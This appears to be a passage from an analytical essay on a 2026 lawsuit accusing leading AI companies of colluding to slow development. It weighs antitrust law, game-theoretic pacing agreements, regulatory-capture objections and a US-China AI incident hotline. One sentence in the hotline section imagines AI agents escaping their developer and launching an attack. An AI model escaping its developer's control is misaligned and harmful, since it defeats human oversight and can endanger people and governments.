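In a lawsuit reported on 21 September, consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To win under the Sherman Act, the consumers would have to prove an agreement, which American courts generally don't infer merely because competitors behave alike. Four executives praised the same idea on the same day, but only two made a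 promise that day, and it concerned evaluators rather than output. The earlier talks about a standards body would be stronger evidence of contact between the companies, although contact about testing and auditing is not an agreement to slow development.

In game theory, either an explicit agreement or a silent understanding can be an equilibrium. Silent understandings carry less legal risk, which gives companies a reason to prefer them, but they are harder to start without an agreed date and speed.

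The threat of lawsuits also lowers the value of restraint. In the repeated version of Gan's game, suppose that expected legal costs reduce each side's yearly payoff from mutual restraint by 0.5, to 2.0. For the agreement to hold, the weight each side gives to next year's payoff must then be at least 0.55, up from 0.32, so some agreements that patient companies could have kept would fail.

A waiver from Congress would remove this burden, but it would not make companies keep their promises. They would still need inspections and a credible response to any breach.

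### Whether pacing protects the leaders

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel in a more ordinary sense. Strict rules would burden new companies more than rich, established ones, and might also restrict the free, open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. The leading companies could also spend less on training without fearing that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

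Gan's example gives the last point some support, because 0.6 of the 1.5 that each side gains from mutual restraint is money saved. Companies that only wanted to cut costs could make the same agreement as companies that feared a catastrophe.

AI Central makes a similar charge about the White House accord. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. The signatories would then already comply with rules they had written themselves, while smaller developers would have to build the same organisation from nothing. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors.

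Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the influence of the company currently ahead. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay.

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, but Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues weren't faking their concern. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, says that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is debating AI regulation openly and mostly distrusts the industry.

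A sincere proposal can still shut out competitors, so sincerity doesn't answer the objection. The content of the proposal is better evidence. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An industry seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

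Which companies a rule burdens most depends on where it starts to apply. A limit on the most capable models restricts the leading companies first and leaves a small company free to catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every developer, however capable its models, would mainly burden small ones. A pacing law could therefore avoid much of the harm that the critics fear, although the leading companies will strongly influence where legislators set the threshold.

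### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments both responded coldly to the idea of slowing down. Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that reading easier by calling for tighter export controls.

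The White House nevertheless announced a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents during President Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In his second essay, Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he mentioned no limit on development that either country had accepted.

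A hotline lets the two governments exchange information but imposes no restraint that either could break. Neither government has agreed to tell the other how many chips it has, admit inspectors or hold back any model. After an accident, such as an attack by AI agents that escaped their developer, the affected government could use the hotline to ask what had happened before assuming that the other had ordered the attack.

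A channel for discussing ambiguous evidence would become more valuable if the two countries ever agreed to pause. Arguments over such evidence use up the time available to respond, so shortening them would help the pause last. But a government that had cheated could use the channel to delay the other's response, and the officials receiving its explanation would need an independent way to check it.
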